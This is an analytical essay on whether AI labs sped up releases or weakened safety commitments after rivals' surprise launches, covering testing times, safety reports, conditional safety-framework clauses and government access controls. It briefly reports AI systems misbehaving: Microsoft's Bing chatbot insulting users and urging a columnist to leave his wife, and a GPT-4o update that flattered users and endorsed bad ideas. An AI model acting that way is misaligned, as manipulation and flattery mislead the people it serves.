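Labs can also be expected to make their promises depend on what rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han include such a strategy in a simulation of their game, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move. Two copiers who both start Safe stay that way, but if one plays Unsafe even once, the Unsafe move passes back and forth between them indefinitely. An adjustment clause, which lets a lab change its promises in response to rivals, makes the lab something like a copier. The clause may discourage rivals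 from being careless if they fear the response, but it also lets one lab's carelessness spread to others that did not want to relax their standards. After a surprise release from a less cautious competitor, more labs can be expected to adopt such clauses, and some that already have them can be expected to use them.

The models could still be right if none of this turned up. A lab with a large lead, or one that doesn't much mind losing, should carry on as before, and nobody has a direct measure of enmity between companies. The models predict the strongest response from the lab whose lead has just shrunk most, so OpenAI is the one to watch after R1, because R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model.

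## Release calendars and company statements: did rivals ship sooner?

OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, eleven days after DeepSeek R1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3. This timing is weak evidence that rivals launched early, as the race models predict, because the big labs release models so often that one of them will usually ship something within two weeks of any date. OpenAI had also announced a date for o3-mini a month before R1 came out.

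### Signs that a company moved a date

The best evidence that a rival's success sped up a release is a dated plan from before that success. If a company promised a product for September but shipped it in June, a few weeks after the rival's success, the rival may have prompted the change. An internal order to hurry is also good evidence, though it shows only that managers wanted to ship sooner, not that they did. A visibly unfinished product is weaker evidence, because companies also release faulty products without pressure from rivals. Executives' explanations are weaker still, because executives like to look fast when investors fear they are falling behind and careful when critics accuse them of rushing.

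In the cases below, "documented" means a plan, an order or a public commitment ties the company's change of course to the rival. "Plausible" means the motive and timing fit, but the evidence is incomplete or comes from anonymous sources. "Coincidence" means nothing links the two releases except their timing, or the company made its plan before the rival's surprise release.

A company can launch a finished, tested model early without cutting any testing, but if it rushes a product that doesn't exist yet, it must fit both building and testing into the shortened schedule.

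### How often a release would follow by chance

If labs release models independently at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of at least one release in the next w days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

At three notable models a month, λ is 0.1, and the chance of at least one within ten days of any date is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Here are some other rates and windows:

| Notable models per month | Within 3 days | Within 10 days | Within 30 days |
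|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 49% | 86% |
| 3 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 39% | 81% | 99% |

The real rate in the summer of 2026 was probably in this range. Anthropic released models on 28 May, 9 June, 30 June and 24 July (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reached its first users in the weeks before K3. Leaving out Opus 5, the release in question, the two companies made four releases in the 49 days before K3 appeared on 16 July. At that rate, the chance that one of them would release a model within ten days was about 56%, and within eight days about 48%. Starting the count on a release day inflates the rate a little, but the count also omits Google, Meta and xAI, so the true chance of a "response" from some large US lab was probably higher.

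Earlier that year, labs released models in a similar sequence, though there was far less alarm to prompt it. According to *Kimi K2 vs Claude Opus vs GPT-5 Coding 2026*, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine days later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex followed Anthropic's announcement by twenty minutes. Twenty minutes is too short to prepare a model launch, so either the two US labs picked the same day by chance, or one had heard about the other's plans.

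A single release after a shock is therefore weak evidence that the shock had an effect. Suppose a shock doubled the rate of releases from three a month to six. The chance of seeing at least one within ten days would rise from 63% to 86%, so someone who was evenly split on whether the shock had an effect should be only about 58% confident after seeing one. Counting releases over many episodes would work better, but not by much. Across six shocks, the expected total in ten-day windows would be six releases with no effect and twelve with a doubling. A researcher who inferred an effect from eleven or more releases would be wrong about 4% of the time when there was no effect, and would detect a real doubling only about two times in three. The formula also assumes that labs choose their dates independently, and the twenty-minute gap suggests that they sometimes don't.

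So the evidence has to come from plans, orders and products.

### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, the conversational model that later powered its Bard chatbot, in May 2021, but had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT was released. After that release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", a company-wide alarm that moves staff and computers onto one problem. Deccan Herald, republishing a New York Times report, described the order as upending existing plans. According to an internal slide presentation, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Fortune (2023) relayed a CNBC report that one of Google's AI teams had been told in a memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT.

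Google also gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of what more than 50 current and former employees later told Wired. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about AI in its Bing search engine. Peers, in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*, thought the timing was no coincidence. Google at first opened the service only to what it called trusted testers, and Fortune (2023) quoted Pichai calling it "experimental". In Google's own promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had done in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became news. Google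 gave the wider public access, through a waiting list in the US and UK, on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

Google's case has all three kinds of evidence. The company abandoned earlier plans, gave an order with a deadline, and showed the product before anyone had checked its one example. Its documented acceleration was mostly faster development. The language model was old, but Google had 100 days to build and test a new chatbot around it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cited a proposed "green lane" for shortening reviews of potential harms, which is evidence about safety practice more than release dates. The newspaper interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Meta staff circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, but these were not orders from management.

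It is harder to judge whether Microsoft shipped sooner. The company announced its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT's release. The chatbot soon insulted users and, in a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against integrating the model so soon.

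Bing's chatbot was certainly unfinished at launch. But Microsoft had been testing Bing chatbots under the code name Sydney before ChatGPT came out, and a user in India had already complained about Sydney's rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. So ChatGPT did not cause the project, though it may have convinced Microsoft that the public would tolerate a flawed chatbot, or that Bing could take search users from Google before Google reacted. ChatGPT may plausibly have brought the launch forward, but this is not documented, because no launch date set before ChatGPT is public. Microsoft's launch did affect Google, and is probably why Google announced Bard on 6 February.

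### OpenAI after DeepSeek

On the evening of 27 January 2025, the day of the share sell-off, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that a new competitor was invigorating. The Hill quotes the end of the post as "we will pull up some releases." People have since cited this direct statement as proof that DeepSeek made OpenAI hurry.

The most likely candidate for the releases Altman promised is o3-mini, which came out four days later. OpenAI had planned it before R1, although Mercer and colleagues wrote that the company deployed it in response to DeepSeek. OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini on 20 December 2024, and Altman said then that o3-mini would launch around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, he wrote that OpenAI had finalised the model, thanked the outside researchers who had tested it for safety, and said he expected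 to ship it in about two weeks. It shipped exactly two weeks later. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed correctly that the promised releases were related to models OpenAI had already unveiled. The timing of o3-mini was a coincidence, and this is one of the few cases where a public plan is enough to show that.

Altman had also been promoting new products before the shock. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, he told followers in a post quoted by Futurism that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" for them but that they should lower their expectations.

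Deep Research, a tool that browses the web for many minutes and writes a report, is a better candidate. OpenAI launched it on Sunday, 2 February, six days after Altman's post. Mercer and colleagues noted speculation that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but judged it too early to tell. No earlier target date for Deep Research has been published since. A link is plausible, because Sunday launches are unusual and Altman had just said that releases were moving up. But OpenAI had already released Operator, another agent that uses the web, on 23 January. A company launching a series of agents would probably have launched this one in the first quarter anyway, so DeepSeek could have moved it by weeks at most.

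The full o3 model came out later than planned. In December Altman had said it would follow shortly after o3-mini. In February he announced that OpenAI would not ship it as a separate model, and in April he changed his mind. OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025, eleven weeks after o3-mini. Before the shock, OpenAI had publicly given rough release dates for only two of these models. o3-mini arrived on time and o3 arrived late, which does not fit a general rush to release.

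Altman's statement may still be true. In Kantrowitz's December 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, he disclosed that OpenAI had declared its own code red over DeepSeek. Okemwa's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year* reported Altman's view that DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products, that such alarms usually lasted six to eight weeks, and that the company would probably declare one or two a year for a long time. Little is known about what the code red after R1 changed. An alarm can change which features engineers work on, or how much computing a team gets, without changing any model's launch date.

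### Open weights, six months later

R1's clearest effect on OpenAI took more than six months to appear. Asked about open models a few days after the sell-off, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority. On 31 March OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. It postponed the release from June to later in the summer, then again in July for more safety tests. The two gpt-oss models came out on 5 August 2025, 197 days after R1.

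Taboga counts gpt-oss among the American responses to Chinese open models, alongside Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Gemma is a poor example, because Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1. The case for gpt-oss is strong, because OpenAI's chief executive publicly changed his position within days of the R1 shock, and the company then did what he had said it should do.

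R1 appears to have changed what OpenAI released, but OpenAI did not rush the release. It had no earlier date to bring forward, and it missed its own target twice. Taboga compares such releases to open-source software in the 1990s, when established vendors learned to give one layer away and earn money from the layers around it. On that account, a lab can publish a model weaker than its best one with little harm to its main business, so OpenAI never had much reason to race.

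### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

OpenAI declared its best-known alarm in December 2025 after a US rival, Google, released Gemini 3 on 18 November. The model was strong enough to threaten OpenAI's technical lead. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Gemini's app had also been growing, steadily rather than suddenly, from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in the third-quarter results. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but its web visits had fallen in November for the second time that year.

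Altman's memo put several projects on hold, including advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser degree, agents, so that staff could focus on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5.

Did OpenAI bring GPT-5.2 forward? There is evidence on both sides:

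- 9to5Mac relayed a report by The Verge, based on people familiar with the plans, that the update would arrive sooner than expected and that OpenAI had chosen 9 December.
- TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* mentioned reports that some employees had asked for a later release so that they could improve the model.
- Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the model had been in the works for many months (Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, carries the fullest account).
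- Other OpenAI executives told reporters it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

Kahn noted that selected customers, including the legal start-up Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" by the launch. If that means three weeks or more, they had a nearly finished model by about 20 November, before the memo and roughly when Google released Gemini 3.

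This evidence fits an early launch of an existing model, and it conflicts with Simo's denial less than it might seem to. GPT-5.2 could have taken many months to build even if its launch moved from late December to December 11. The anonymous reports point to a shift of days or weeks, while the denials mostly concern when work began. The code red is documented. The earlier date is plausible, and the strongest of the plausible cases, because employees' requests for a later release imply that someone had decided on an earlier one.

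The alarm may also have sped up development. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap said at a conference that a big part of the code red was to push "the rate at which we see improvement" in the models (Fortune, 2025). Any such gain would show up in releases after GPT-5.2. OpenAI planned to end the alarm in late January 2026, after eight weeks, with a second large update. The alarm also delayed the advertising and shopping products, because moving staff to one product slows others. Counting only the releases that followed would therefore overstate how much faster the company became.

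Altman told Kantrowitz that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than OpenAI had feared. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had earlier declared code reds over both Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek. OpenAI therefore seems to react to strong competitors generally, whether they win sudden mass adoption or just make ordinary progress.

### After Kimi K3

The morning after K3's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within three days Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, introduced an early version of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. By 24 July Google had released new Gemini models and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. Taboga presents Google's and Anthropic's releases as competitive responses to K3.

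Alibaba's release is the most suspicious of the three, because a company that wanted to be in the news the same week might label a model a preview and promise the weights for later. But labs often publish previews, and Moonshot itself had launched K3 with its weights still to come, so a link is plausible but unproven.

There is no known earlier date, internal order or sign of an unfinished product to suggest that Anthropic rushed Opus 5. The company had been releasing a model every two to four weeks since late May, and 24 days had passed since the last one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so Anthropic had settled much of the training two months before K3. Journalists also disagreed about which rival had prompted the launch. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude model comes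 close to Fable 5* (2026) introduced Opus 5 with the phrase "not to be outdone", referring to Google, whose Gemini models had just appeared. Because the launch fits both triggers equally well, its timing is weak evidence for either. On present evidence the timing of both Opus 5 and the Gemini models is a coincidence, though either company could have moved its launch by a few days without leaving any public trace.

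Muse shows how release timing alone can mislead. Meta's app passed ChatGPT on the US iPhone chart on 18 September 2026, and four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Nobody seems to have called it a response to Muse, since it was aimed at programmers and office work and Muse is a consumer assistant. It was also Anthropic's first release after publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the frontier. If observers had seen the two products as rivals, the four-day gap would have looked like strong evidence that Anthropic had rushed.

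| Release | Days after the rival's release | What the company may have sped up | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard (announcement) | 68, after ChatGPT | Development of the product | Documented |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | 69, after ChatGPT | Launch of a product in testing | Plausible |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 11, after R1 | Nothing: on schedule | Coincidence |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 13, after R1 | Launch, by weeks at most | Plausible |
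| OpenAI gpt-oss | 197, after R1 | Nothing: a new plan, carried out late | Documented |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 23, after Gemini 3 | Launch of a nearly finished model | Plausible |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 3, after K3 | Launch of an early version | Plausible |
| Google's Gemini models, July 2026 | 8 or fewer, after K3 | Unknown | Coincidence |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8, after K3 | Unknown | Coincidence |

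Bard is the only case in which a company demonstrably sped up a product's development, and that was in early 2023, when Google had no public chatbot.

### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

Taboga found no public evidence that US labs keep a stock of trained models to release when a competitor gets ahead. Labs almost certainly have unreleased models, but the claim that they hold them back to answer rivals is much stronger.

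A lab that releases models regularly will have some waiting simply because testing and launch preparation take time. A standard result from the study of queues, Little's law, gives the average number waiting as

$$N = \lambda W$$

where λ is the rate of release and W is the average wait. Anthropic was releasing about two models a month in mid-2026. If each spent only two weeks between the end of training and its launch, the company would have had one finished model on hand at any given time. With a two-month wait it would have had four. A rival's surprise would nearly always find something in the pipeline, and no strategy is needed to explain it.

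Some models have waited months for release. According to *Moonshot's Red Queen*, Anthropic finished the initial training of its Mythos model in February 2026, shared a preview with selected organisations in April, and released Fable 5, a version for general use, in June. ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that sends questions on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. Testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before its limited release. Anthropic held Mythos back because it thought the model too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for general access. Altman told staff that OpenAI staggered GPT-5.6 because the federal government had asked it to, The Information reported. These reasons are enough to explain both delays, even if neither company had a strategy of holding models in reserve.

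Opus 5 is unlikely to have been held in reserve. Its training data runs into May, which left at most twelve weeks for the rest of its training, testing and launch preparations. A lab that holds a model back for strategic reasons also forgoes revenue, and the model loses value quickly when competitors are only two or three months behind. Holding one back makes sense mainly for a lab that is comfortably ahead, short of computing capacity, or worried about what the model can do.

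*Moonshot's Red Queen* makes a different prediction, that a cautious lab might shorten its waits because of K3 and believe it was being responsible. If open models will match a new capability within months, withholding it protects the public for less time and also keeps it from defenders, such as the companies that patch software. The argument has some force for cyber security, where the same skill finds holes and fixes them, but much less for biological weapons, where defenders gain little from wider access. Evidence for the prediction would be a drop in the wait between finished training and general release, measured across several models before and after July 2026. Outsiders cannot yet measure this because labs rarely publish the date on which training ended.

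### Price cuts and free access

A company can respond to a rival's surprise release without releasing a new model. Changing a price takes an afternoon, so a price cut can follow within days.

Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February 2025, noted that OpenAI had already cut prices twice in recent days and faced growing pressure to let users see its models' reasoning. o3-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than its predecessor o1-mini had cost at launch and almost exactly twice the price of R1. Three days after R1's release and four days before the sell-off, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, their first reasoning model. DeepSeek was offering R1 for free in its app. On 5 February OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, and a day later it began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning.

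These changes fit R1 more closely than any of OpenAI's launch dates do. R1 was cheap, free to use in an app and showed its reasoning, and OpenAI made changes on all three points within three weeks. No order or memo connects the changes to DeepSeek, and prices per token had been falling for years, so the link is graded "plausible". The evidence is still stronger than for Deep Research, which has the same grade, because matching a rival on price, free access and visible reasoning is less likely to be chance than launching at a similar time.

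Prices after K3 are less telling. 李, in *中国模型加速AI明星"内卷"，Anthropic上新Claude Opus 5*, read Opus 5 as a new stage in a price war with cheap Chinese models because it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Anthropic (2026) made the same comparison with Fable 5 in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. But as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the new model cost the same as Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks before K3, so Anthropic had improved the model without changing the price. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, highlighted a setting that lets users trade capability against cost, which suits businesses that were already worried about their AI bills. Opus 5.5 then cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. Pressure from cheaper Chinese and American models probably contributed to this trend, but it was under way before July, and K3 was not especially cheap.

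Free access and lower prices speed up deployment in the sense that more people use a given model sooner. OpenAI could offer o3-mini to hundreds of millions of free users without running new tests. That would be less cautious only if the existing tests had assumed a smaller or more careful group of users.

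## Safety documents and test records: did caution give way?

Release dates are weak evidence of caution, but outsiders can observe four better signs: how long testers had with a model, whether the lab published a safety report at launch, what its written commitments require, and what harm followed. Labs control most of this evidence, except what employees leak and what users discover.

### Time for testing

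On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its March 2023 release, while testers of the reasoning model o3 had days.

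Time matters because some abilities take a while to find. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months in. If testers find a given hazard at a steady rate, after an average wait of τ, the chance that they have found it by time t is

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

If τ is two months, six months of testing finds the hazard 95% of the time, and one week finds it 11% of the time.

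OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Fitting six months of testing into one week would require working about 26 times faster. Software can reach that speed when the lab already knows what to look for, since it can run thousands of attempts overnight, but it helps much less with dangers nobody has thought of.

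OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires automated "scalable evaluations" of every covered model before deployment. Slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or trials in a biology laboratory, happen when an internal Safety Advisory Group asks for them, which makes them the easiest tests to drop. The race models predicted that labs would drop this sort of test first.

The most solid evidence about o3 comes from METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI agents can do, because its complaint is on the record. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it ran its evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around the model, so it expected that more effort would have produced higher performance. The Decoder adds that testers sometimes had intermediate versions of a model, which OpenAI considered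 almost identical to the final ones.

OpenAI's short testing period for o3 looks more like a habit of fixing the launch date first than a panic over DeepSeek. The Decoder's account names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) names DeepSeek. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the tests for GPT-4o into a single week that May, eight months before R1 came out. OpenAI denied cutting corners then too. OpenAI also released o3 later than planned, so the testers' few days came at the end of a long wait.

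### Safety reports at launch

A system card or model card is a lab's public report on the tests it ran on a model and the results. In 2023 the leading US labs promised the White House that they would publish such reports for significant new models, but in the six months after R1 the reports were often late.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January | Same day |
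| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February, 23 days later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April | Same day |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later |

DeepSeek may have led OpenAI to launch Deep Research sooner. OpenAI published its safety report 23 days after the launch, when it opened the tool to many more people. The report said that the company had finished its safety tests before the first subscribers got the tool. If that is accurate, OpenAI hurried the launch ahead of the report but still finished the tests first. Nobody outside the company could check this until the report came out.

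Google explained its delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no separate report because it was not a frontier model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the missing report for Grok 4. None of these three releases closely followed a surprise release.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day after GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, "just as" it had for a list of earlier products. That list includes Deep Research, whose findings came out three weeks after the product, so the promise, as OpenAI understood it, allowed such a delay. OpenAI also decides which releases count as frontier.

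DeepSeek set a lower standard than any of the other labs. Its January 2025 paper on R1 described training and benchmark scores but included no safety evaluation.

### The adjustment clause

OpenAI published that update to its safety framework on 15 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times article and one day before o3. In it, OpenAI wrote that if a less careful rival releases a high-risk system, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, criticized this line. It also reported criticism of OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies covered it.

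Under the full framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, with information to prove it. The last condition would stop two labs with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab in the field.

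The reasoning behind the clause is about marginal risk, meaning the risk that one lab's model adds to what exists already. Let r be the yearly chance that someone uses the lab's model to cause a severe harm, and σ the probability that the same person could have done it with the rival's model. The lab then adds

$$(1-\sigma)\,r$$

Suppose weaker safeguards would raise r from 1% to 5%. With no substitute available, that adds 4 percentage points to the overall risk. If σ is 0.9, it adds 0.4 points, which is still an increase, so a lot depends on how OpenAI would interpret "meaningfully".

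A larger problem is that the argument works only for misuse. A terrorist can switch to the rival's chatbot, but if a model can cause harm by itself, a dangerous model at another lab does not make it any safer. Elsewhere, the framework treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate threats with separate safeguards, but the clause covers a whole capability area without distinguishing them.

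Kimi K3's weak safeguards against cyber attacks brought it fairly close to the situation the clause describes. But its skills were too far behind those of the best US models to make it a good substitute (σ was low). OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment, and a month later it raised its requirements.

Clauses that tie a lab's safeguards to what its rivals do predate R1. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Google DeepMind's framework of 4 February 2025 made some protections conditional on others adopting them. Under Meta's framework, published a day earlier, the test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This has a similar effect, because a capability that a rival has already released is no longer unique. Both frameworks came out about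 a week after the DeepSeek sell-off, but companies had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them by the Paris summit of February 2025, which explains the timing.

### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, as quoted by Firstpost. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that the pause applied when those safeguards were missing.

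Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). In exchange, the company added public safety goals that it will grade itself on, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

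Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim that they were safe without proving them dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models had arrived by the end.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company could not meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

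Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer carries the fuller quotation). Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it. The revision therefore does not look like a reaction to a particular release. It came thirteen months after R1 and almost five months before K3, and Anthropic did not name DeepSeek or any other rival product in its stated reasons.

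Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its competitors' progress, and an appendix to the policy sets out three situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety cases, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it does. If a competitor merely adopts a better precaution at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but may not delay.

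Anthropic makes no firm commitment for the adoption shock that people worry about, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". K3 was far below the "highly capable" threshold, so it did not free Anthropic from any commitment. A future surprise release at that level could, because Anthropic is no longer obliged to wait once its lead shrinks.

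A real promise got weaker, for reasons that had been building up for years. Parts of Anthropic's policy had already loosened before R1, when the October 2024 version doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Other changes accompanied Anthropic's own launches. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security standard had to stop, and the standard took effect that month. Even so, this was the strictest standard Anthropic had applied, and it came four months after DeepSeek's success.

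### Looser rules at consumer launches

Image and video tools pose smaller dangers than AI that could help with weapons or cyber attacks, but their rules are public and anyone can test them. When OpenAI launched its image generator on 25 March 2025, it allowed realistic images of adult public figures, who could opt out, and hateful symbols in educational settings. Its previous generator had blocked much of this. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals to preventing specific real-world harms. OpenAI also began refusing requests to imitate living artists, but still allowed the house styles of studios such as Ghibli.

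These looser rules and a safety report were already in place on launch day, before people began redrawing their photographs, so the craze cannot have caused the loosening. Competition might have contributed, as xAI's Grok had been producing pictures of politicians since August 2024.

OpenAI tightened Sora's restrictions after launch. When the app was released on 30 September 2025, it required living people's consent before users could put them in videos, but it allowed dead celebrities, and copyright holders had to object if they didn't want their characters used. Users filled the feed with dead celebrities and copyrighted characters. On 3 October Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get control closer to an opt-in. On 16 October OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained, and four days later it promised the actor Bryan Cranston and the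 actors' union stronger protection against unauthorised likenesses.

Here the app's popularity led to stricter rules, because it brought the abuses to the attention of people able to take legal action. OpenAI still thought through copyright after release, when thousands of the videos were already on other sites. A slower launch with the same first-day rules would probably have led to the same complaints later.

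The clearest case of harm after a launch in this period was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its own review, the company admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It shipped the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. No competitor was involved, so the case shows that a company can override its testers without pressure from a rival if it measures success by what users like.

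### The Paris summit

Governments began a series of summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, two weeks after the DeepSeek sell-off, was called the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice president, said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in France, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days, the European Commission dropped a planned law on AI liability, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

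It is tempting to credit DeepSeek with the change of mood, and President Trump had called the app a wake-up call for American industry. But most of the change was already under way:

- France had chosen the name and the broader agenda in 2024.
- Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January, a week before R1.
- Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, the day R1 came out, having promised to do so during his campaign.

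Vance would almost certainly have given much the same speech if nobody had downloaded DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have mattered more to the Europeans, who had just watched a latecomer catch up on what looked like a small budget. That would have strengthened the case their governments were already making for investment.

The turn affected labs. A year later, Anthropic listed a policy climate that favoured competitiveness among its reasons for giving up the unconditional pause.

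### Washington decides who gets a model

By the summer of 2026 the same administration was slowing releases. In June it blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, then restored it after weeks of negotiation, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republishes a CNBC report. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models.

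OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government approved, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing the limit. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model to clear such a process.

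According to CNBC's sources, the government moved in mid-July from making requests to deciding who got access to new models. Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse that the White House set up with companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities, would make those decisions. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." The denial may be legally correct, but a lab that had just seen Anthropic's models blocked for weeks would still have had a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily.

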